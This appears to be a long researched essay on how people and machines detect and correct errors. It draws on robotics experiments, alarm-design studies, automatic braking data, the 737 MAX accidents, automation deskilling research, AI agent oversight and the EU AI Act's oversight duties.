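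When the robot misread the person's response and went for the wrong object, the person's brain produced a second error signal, about twice as strong as the first. The classifier was 74% accurate on these second signals. The robot did not act on them in the experiment, but a future version could use them to reverse a mistaken switch.

A one-bit error signal is enough to correct a choice between two options, but not among three or more. In a sequel, *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had a robot choose among three drilling targets. If the robot had switched at random after learning that its choice was wrong, it would have reached the right target only half the time. The brain signal, which was fast but unreliable, therefore only stopped the robot. The person then made the correction with a slower, more precise signal, flicking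 their hand left or right to move through the targets while electrodes on the forearm detected the gesture. A gesture also stopped the robot if the system had missed the brain signal.

### A comparison with error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over noisy lines also have to choose between detecting errors and correcting them. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. These two valid words differ in three places, so the code has a minimum distance of 3.

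Suppose the only valid words are 000 and 111, and the sender transmits 000. If noise flips one digit and the receiver gets 001, a majority vote recovers 000. If noise flips two digits and the receiver gets 011, the vote wrongly gives 111. A receiver that only detects errors can catch both cases, because neither 001 nor 011 is a valid word. In general, a code with minimum distance *D* can detect up to *D* − 1 errors or correct up to (*D* − 1)/2, rounded down. Correction is harder because the receiver must also work out which valid word the sender meant.

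A return channel lets the receiver detect an error and ask the sender to try again. Suppose noise flips each digit independently with 5% probability. Majority voting leaves about 0.7% of the original digits wrong. Rejecting words with detected errors and requesting them again leaves about 0.015% wrong, and the sender transmits each word 1.17 times on average.

Similarly, if the wage entered at the benefits office disagrees with the pay stub, a reviewer who trusts both equally can detect the error but not correct it. A bank statement would provide a third copy of the wage, and the reviewer could accept the value that two of the three share. Without one, the office can ask the applicant.

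*Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task* (Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot with a routine that resembles a request to resend. People arranged six objects on a shelf, and the robot scanned the shelf and presented its record of where each object was. If the person said the record was wrong, the robot moved to one side and scanned again. The person did not have to say which part of the record was wrong.

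The analogy fails in some important ways. The sender of a data message has the correct message, and the noise in the example strikes each copy independently. A caseworker who thinks that take-home pay is the right figure will enter it again however often the office asks, and an AI system may repeat its mistake for a similar reason. Scanning from a new position made sense because an object hidden from one angle may be visible from another. Plausible errors resemble noise that turns 000 into 111, which no check on the form of the message can reveal. An engineer can calculate how many flips a code will catch, but nobody can guarantee how many errors a person will catch in an agent's report.

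### Showing a person what a machine has done

The robot could not detect that its record was wrong, and the person could see the shelf but not the record. Frijns and colleagues therefore compared three ways of presenting the record to 31 people at a technology museum in Vienna: speech, a picture on the robot's tablet, and both together. Each person tried all three.

The robot made at least one mistake in 58 of 122 scans, usually by failing to register an object. People noticed most of these mistakes, however the robot presented its record. Their judgement was wrong or incomplete in 9 of 93 interactions: five with speech alone, two with the tablet alone and two with both. Frijns and colleagues considered these too few to compare. Speech could plausibly be worse, since a listener has to remember which objects the robot has mentioned to notice that one is missing.

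Twenty-three participants preferred using the tablet and speech together, seven preferred the tablet alone, and one preferred speech alone. Participants also reported less frustration with the combination, though frustration ratings were low throughout. People who have to check a machine every day may do so more willingly if checking is less frustrating, but the preference is not evidence of better detection.

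In seven interactions, people detected an error in the robot's record but told the robot that the record was correct, then described the error on a questionnaire. An experiment that measures detection by questionnaire can therefore overstate the share of errors that people report to the corrector.

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking six objects, because there is far more to show. Participants in the Magentic-UI study found its log long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three shorter displays on 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study:

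| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Time spent on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 427 s |
| Citation | A short written account with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 s |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 542 s |

The flowchart seems to have reassured people. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step. The specification directed people's attention to the result, including information the agent had failed to find. However, each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification.

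The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the ordinary log for four and an improved display for the other four. The improved display kept the full log and added a specification whose items linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Overall accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the improved display, a difference too small to mean much.

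The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because they rejected two fewer right answers. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 without it, although chance could explain this difference. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it.

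The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence, because they looked like the results of a check. The researchers prepared the displays by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday use.

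### Graded alarms and confidence ratings

A detector can usually estimate roughly how suspicious an item is, but a yes-or-no alarm discards most of that information. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, keeps more of it by using several levels, such as yellow for a possible error and red for a probable one.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), tested this on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums while a monitoring system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect. Each of the three versions of the system raised 68 alerts and had the same underlying ability to tell faulty containers from good ones.

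| System | Alert level | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| One warning level | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with the yes-or-no alarm ignored almost half of the alerts and had no way to tell which ones to ignore. Those with graded alarms ignored more of the alerts that were probably false. At these rates, the number of needless repairs would fall from about 22 with the yes-or-no alarm to 11 with one warning level and 9 with two. The number of faulty containers repaired would rise only from about 16 to 18 with one warning level and 20 with two. This fits the results of Wiczorek and colleagues, who found a significant drop in needless repairs but not in missed faults.

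The yes-or-no alarm conveyed about 0.15 bits of information per container. Adding one warning level raised this to 0.28, and adding two raised it to 0.32. But the students treated the four-level system (green, yellow, amber and red) almost as if it had two, ignoring yellow and usually acting on amber and red. A yes-or-no alarm that sounded only at amber or red would convey about 0.25 bits, so moving the threshold could provide much of the benefit.

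A later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019), supports this. It added a third alarm to the comparison, a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. Both the strict alarm and the four-level alarm helped people separate real faults from false ones better than the original yes-or-no alarm did. People missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though it stayed silent for more of them, presumably because they acted on it more often when it sounded.

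Graded alarms can also make detection worse than yes-or-no alarms do. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students look for forbidden items in X-ray images of bags with the help of a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 70% and 80%, the type of alarm made no significant difference. At 90%, students were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones with the graded alarm than with the yes-or-no alarm, and did worse than the system would have done alone. Each level of reliability had only six students, so this result is a reason to test a graded alarm before introducing it, but it doesn't show that graded alarms are worse in general.

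Confidence ratings are a finer version of the same idea. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked 56 students to steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An automated aid recommended a turn, and half of the students also saw its confidence rating. When the advice was wrong, students followed it 61% of the time if they saw the rating and 51% if they didn't. The rating did not significantly change how often students followed either wrong or correct advice.

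The ratings themselves may be partly to blame:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |

The ratings varied by only 15 percentage points, while the aid's accuracy varied by 41. Advice rated "78%" was always right, but the rating gave students good reason to doubt it. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about ratings that match a system's real accuracy.

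In another experiment in the same paper, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took the rules of navigation into account, including the rule that a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other. When the aid correctly recommended turning left, against this rule, students complied 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study of an aid that ignored the rules. They also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%. This explanation may have helped them judge when the advice was justified, but the aid's method had also changed, and the two studies used different students.

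Letting people look at the evidence has a clearer effect. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, again in a simulated chemical plant. People ignored many alarms when most were false and they could not check them. When they could inspect the data behind an alarm, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Linking an alarm to its evidence therefore works best when the person has time to check it.

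### When a message says too much

A proposed fix saves the corrector the most work, but it can also anchor them, which means that their own answer stays too close to the suggestion. Let *g* be the share of proposed fixes that are right and *u* the share of wrong ones that the corrector accepts anyway. If the corrector accepts every right proposal and otherwise works as well as they would without one, their success rate on real errors is:

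*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *u*)*c*

Suppose the corrector repairs 80% of errors without help and 70% of proposals are right. The proposals help if the corrector accepts fewer than about 58% of the wrong ones. If at least 80% of the proposals are right, they can't lower the success rate on real errors, even if the corrector accepts all of them.

False flags are a greater danger, because every proposed change to a correct item is wrong. In the invented office, where 5% of items are wrong, the AI detector raises 95 false flags. A careful person who receives only the flags wrongly changes about five of those items. If each flag came with a plausible replacement and the person accepted half of them, they would wrongly change about 47, more than the 45 wrong items the detector correctly flagged. A detector with many false alarms should therefore send the location and evidence without a proposed fix.

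Even a simple mark on an image can mislead. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching for cancers raised more false alarms when a computer gave an incorrect cue than when it gave none. Incorrect cues did more damage when people asked to see them than when the cues appeared automatically. This may be because people give more weight to cues they ask for, or because they ask mostly about images they are already unsure of.

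Sharing information can also make the detector's and corrector's errors more alike. A corrector who reads the detector's reasoning may adopt a mistaken assumption from it, and their agreement then adds little assurance. Withholding everything would keep their judgements independent, but the corrector would have to repeat the search. One compromise is to send the location and evidence first and reveal the proposed fix only after the corrector has written down their own. This takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer, as many of the clinicians in the earlier diagnostic studies did.

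Separating the repair from the final check is safer. The corrector needs the detector's evidence to find the fault quickly, but whoever checks the repair can use evidence that neither of them has seen. In the benefits office, the detector could send the caseworker the wage field and the line of the pay stub that contradicts it. A reviewer could then compare the new figure with the employer's payroll record, which would also reveal any error in the pay stub itself.

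## Automatic correction and a person's ability to step in

Some errors do harm within seconds, before a person can receive and understand a flag, so the machine that detects such an error may also have to correct it. People then get less practice at making corrections and may struggle to step in when the machine itself makes an error.

### Whether a handover fits in the time available

Handing an error over to a person works only if four steps fit into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

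detection + message + understanding + action ≤ time available

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary car 80 metres ahead. Without braking, it would hit that car in 3.2 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 39 metres to stop. That leaves 41 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, for everything that must happen before the brakes take hold. The times in the table are invented.

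| Step | Warning, distracted driver | Warning, attentive driver | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the car | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Driver notices the warning and looks | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | none |
| Driver understands the danger | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | none |
| Driver's foot reaches the brake | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | none |
| Brakes take hold | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.5 s |
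| Result | Hits the car at 43 km/h | Stops 11 m short | Stops 28 m short |

The distracted driver is about 0.4 seconds too slow. The warning still helps, because a car at 43 km/h has less than a quarter of the energy it has at 90 km/h.

A designer could save this driver by sounding the warning earlier, when the other car is 82 metres away. Automatic braking can wait until the gap is 44 metres, which is 1.5 seconds later. By then an attentive driver will often have braked already, or the car ahead will have moved off. A machine that makes the correction itself can therefore wait for stronger evidence than one that has to leave time for a person. But its mistakes may do more harm. A driver can ignore a false warning, but needless hard braking may cause the car behind to crash into them.

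Correction success (*c*) should include only corrections made in time. If a driver has time to brake in only half of emergencies, and brakes correctly in 90% of those, *c* is 45%.

### Warnings and automatic braking on the road

Cars allow an unusually large comparison of the two arrangements. A forward-collision warning detects the danger and leaves the driver to brake, while automatic emergency braking detects the danger and applies the brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that cars with automatic braking had about 40% fewer rear-end crashes and cars with only a warning had 23% fewer, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Automatic Braking Reduces Rear-End Crashes* (2016).

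A partnership of carmakers and the US government later made the comparison with far more data. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, combined equipment records for 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 states. The table gives the estimated reduction in crashes in which the equipped car rear-ended another, with 95% confidence intervals.

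| Crashes | Warning only | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
| With an injury | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |

For every 100 crashes among cars with neither system, there would be 84 among cars with only the warning and 51 among cars that also brake automatically. Automatic braking thus prevents about 39% of the crashes that remain with the warning alone.

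Some of that difference may come from the cars rather than the allocation. For example, cars with only a warning may have had older or cheaper sensors, so the machine's detection may have improved along with its correction. Aukema and colleagues adjusted for the vehicle's model and year, the driver's age and the driving conditions, but they acknowledge that these adjustments capture drivers' behaviour imperfectly.

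They also lacked data on how far each car had been driven, so they compared how often equipped cars rear-ended other cars with how often other cars rear-ended them. This works if a car's braking system doesn't affect its chance of being rear-ended. If sudden automatic braking raises that chance, the method overstates the benefit. The partnership listed these possible extra crashes as a question for later work.

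The newest figures come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which covers 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1% overall, those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. The overall reduction rose from 45.5% in the oldest cars to 51.6% in the newest. But PARTS could not repeat the earlier comparison because too few new cars had only a warning. Newer insurance data have the same limitation, since every Mazda with automatic braking in IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* also had the warning.

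Automatic correction reduces some other kinds of crashes much less. PARTS found no significant reduction in road-departure crashes with a lane warning alone, and a 5.3% reduction with a warning plus steering assistance. Some drivers may have switched these features off, which the data would not show because they record only what the factory installed. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 8.5%. This system both detects the danger and brakes, so the small effect may be partly due to detection failures, or to how suddenly people step into the road.

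Large trucks are an exception. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that warnings and automatic braking each prevented around 40% of rear-end crashes. When a truck still crashed after either system intervened, it had lost about half its speed before impact. USDOT's *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes* (2025) links warnings to 22% fewer truck crashes of all kinds, based on video from commercial fleets. Truck drivers are professionals whose employers may monitor how they respond, so they may react to a warning in time more often. The fleets that bought each system may also have differed in other ways.

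### When a machine should have the final say

Many designers of aircraft and control rooms follow the principle that a person must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki argues that the principle fails when the person cannot decide in time, and uses an engine failure during take-off as the main example.

The pilot should abandon the take-off if an engine fails below a certain speed, called V1. Above V1, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, so the pilot should continue, climb and make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand what has happened, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false.

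Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this choice and compared the expected losses when the pilot or the computer decides. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. In the model, the pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki proved these results only for the model, so how far they apply to a real aircraft depends on how well anyone can estimate the error rates and losses involved.

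A better display could shorten the handover. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

A machine can announce a correction and carry it out unless the person objects within a set time, which is a middle option between asking permission and acting unasked. This suits a person who may be unable to answer. The engineer William Rouse pointed out that people who most need help are often too busy to ask for it, and this approach also avoids that problem.

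One danger of shared authority is that each party may try to correct the other. Near Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing, then kept trying to land. The autopilot treated the pilot's pushes on the controls as a disturbance and pushed back harder, and the aircraft crashed.

### A successful rescue system and a disastrous one

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets is an example of a machine taking over authority with good results. As Inagaki describes the design, the computer first signals the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up forcefully, the computer does nothing more. Otherwise, it takes control and flies the jet away from the ground.

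The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the jet dived. The trainee could not have responded to any warning, but the system rolled the jet upright and pulled it up while the instructor was still shouting over the radio.

Automatic correction suits this case well. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it mostly intervenes in real emergencies. The correction is nearly always to roll upright and climb, whatever caused the dive, and the pilot soon regains control. A needless climb usually does little harm.

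Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that also corrected the aircraft's path without requiring the pilots' approval. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to a danger that didn't exist and made a safe flight path dangerous. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times before giving control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough.

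The crew could reverse the symptom each time, but the cause remained, so MCAS brought the error back. To stop it for good, they had to work out that the trim system (which adjusts the tail) was at fault and switch off its motor. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the pilots also switched the motor off, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel that replaced it. They apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

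Boeing had counted on pilots to quickly correct unwanted nose-down movements by MCAS, its automatic flight-control software. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced these movements without the sensor failure behind them. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the accident crews did. Because the tests presented the error in isolation, they overstated how well pilots would correct it in a real emergency. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

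The redesigned system compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can no longer push harder than the pilots can pull. These changes reduce false alarms and make a false correction easier to undo.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find it so hard to take over from an automated system when they rarely have to. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where operators watched processes that computers controlled. Designers often automated a job because they considered people unreliable, then left people to handle whatever the designers did not know how to automate, including emergencies.

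Operators who no longer control a process by hand lose their fine timing and lose track of the process's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong.

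Watching is no easier, because people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault. If a pipe slowly leaks and the computer opens a valve to compensate, the pressure looks normal until the valve can't open any further.

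A computer may also be given the job because it makes better decisions than a person, but then the operator has no good way to judge those decisions. Operators also get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process can fail. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the harm would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, operators can use well-practised responses to gain time. They could keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator. Automatic systems should also make their failures obvious, and the 737 MAX's system did not.

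### Experiments on taking over

Looking away from an automated system, even briefly, can slow a person's response when they need to step in. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018), 22 students monitored a simulated vessel that automatically held its position at sea. In half of the runs, they did another task for two minutes before an alarm called them back. Correct responses then took about 25 seconds on average, compared with 15 when the students had been watching throughout.

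Without help, interrupted students chose the right response 58% of the time and the others 80%. Arrows that showed which readings had changed raised the interrupted group's figure to 78%, but those students also had to remember what they had been doing. They still needed about 24 seconds, and the car in the driving example would have crashed long before then.

The part of the job that the machine takes over also seems to matter. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people control a simulation with different amounts of automation. While the automation was working, performance improved most when the machine carried out the chosen actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and left them more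 aware of the situation, but improved performance only slightly.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found a weaker version of the same effect. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students managed faults in a simulated spacecraft's air supply. One group always worked by hand. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third had an aid that also recommended actions, and a fourth had an aid that carried out those actions once the student agreed. After three 40-minute blocks, the groups with aids returned to manual work.

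All three groups that had used an aid diagnosed faults as well as before, and more quickly. The groups that had done the repairs themselves had also become better at keeping the oxygen level within limits, while the group whose aid had done the repairs had become slightly worse. Two hours is too short to forget much, so this group had probably missed practice that the others got. The experiment provides little evidence about how years of automation affect an expert.

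The aids also gave one wrong diagnosis. Between 36% and 50% of each aided group accepted it, with no significant difference between the aids. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to refute it. Having people do the repairs therefore did not make them better at detecting the aid's mistakes.

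### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

These results fit a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They found that more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed, especially when it chose what to do instead of only analysing information.

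Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that this trade-off applies to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Unlike the students in most experiments, professionals know their plant, work in crews and have procedures for failures.

In *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that a change in the degree of automation (DOA) is a poor test of what people lose when the automation stops if the change makes little difference while everything works. Their reply weakens the nuclear study as a refutation of the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about professionals.

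*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. The 737 MAX illustrates why the definition matters. Its automation kept acting on a false reading, rather than stopping or giving bad advice that the crew could reject. Recovering from that takes different skills from taking over when automation stops.

Laboratory studies have also found exceptions. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, as described by Manzey and colleagues, people with the most automated aid recovered better after it failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. That aid acted unless the person vetoed the action within a fixed time, so the time limit may explain the result, rather than the automation. An organisation should therefore test its own staff on realistic failures before assuming that partial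 automation will keep them ready to step in.

### Finding polyps after months with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers rare evidence from professionals doing their ordinary work. The study covered colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

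Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI regularly, and the mix of patients may have changed. The centres also did many more examinations after AI was introduced (1,382, including those with AI), so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% before its introduction. AI usually increases detection, so something else may have reduced the rate in examinations both with and without it.

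The doctors may also have relied on the AI without losing any skill, much as a driver with a reversing camera stops turning round to look. If so, a reminder or some practice might restore their performance quickly. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, and three months is too short to show whether the drop lasts. The study is a good reason to keep measuring how well people perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI permanently deskills them.

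### Agents that repair their own work

An AI agent that fixes its own mistakes saves people a handover, but it can also do harm faster than anyone can read a request for approval. In software, unlike in a moving car, designers can often choose how much time people have to step in. A benefits office can let an agent correct a wage immediately but hold the resulting payment until the next morning. The office then needs rollback tools only for changes it cannot delay.

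Repairs that nobody sees can hide a growing fault. Suppose a faulty import corrupts 20 wage entries every night and an agent fixes them before staff arrive. The records look correct, so nobody investigates the import until it causes an error the agent can't recognise. The agent should report how many repairs it makes and of what kind, even when all of them succeed.

An office can borrow other precautions from the redesigned 737 MAX. If a caseworker reverses an agent's correction, the agent should not make it again without new evidence. Before changing many records, the agent should compare two independent sources. The office should also have a switch that stops the agent without disabling the tools staff need to do the work by hand.

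*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of actions and approving individual steps, and many stop reading what they approve. As they do less of the work themselves, they also know less about it. Companies may then train later models on feedback from these users, which could reward agents for output that merely looks right.

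The paper argues convincingly that having a person present does not guarantee oversight. The claim that agents are already eroding people's skills is less certain, since much of the evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' accounts of their own experience. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes, so the overall error rate could fall even if overseers become less able, though this would not help in cases where only a person could have noticed the error.

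Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them regain an overview, along with training, job rotation and measures to preserve expertise. The office could also have each caseworker complete a few cases a week without the agent, a form of Bainbridge's hands-on period. This would maintain their knowledge of the work and reveal any decline, but it would take time, and it is not yet clear how much practice is enough.

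### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

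- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and failures
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

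These duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties themselves. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the amendment only delayed the requirements.

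The list covers detection and correction, but formally giving people an ability doesn't ensure that they can use it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. A stop button is of little use to someone with 1.6 seconds to react, and some systems, such as one flying an aircraft, can't safely be stopped. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poor oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

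Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call one common legal mistake the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists, such as the one by Fitts and colleagues, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm, add a person who is supposed to be strong in that area, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. It can instead have new weaknesses, such as a slow handover or a reviewer who approves everything.

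Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. The person might be there to correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, treat the people affected with dignity, bear responsibility or slow the process down. A benefits reviewer who is supposed to correct wage figures needs the pay stubs and the authority to change a record. A reviewer who is there so that applicants can explain their circumstances needs time to listen, and may do that job well without catching any errors. If a law requires only "a human", an office can appoint someone to listen to applicants and still claim the safety benefits of having someone correct errors.

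They also want the law to regulate the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisation, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors. This suits time-critical systems because people don't have to exercise oversight during the emergency. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study the system's behaviour over time and change its design. Nobody can review an automatic emergency stop in half a second, but engineers can examine thousands of them afterwards, count the needless ones and adjust the threshold.
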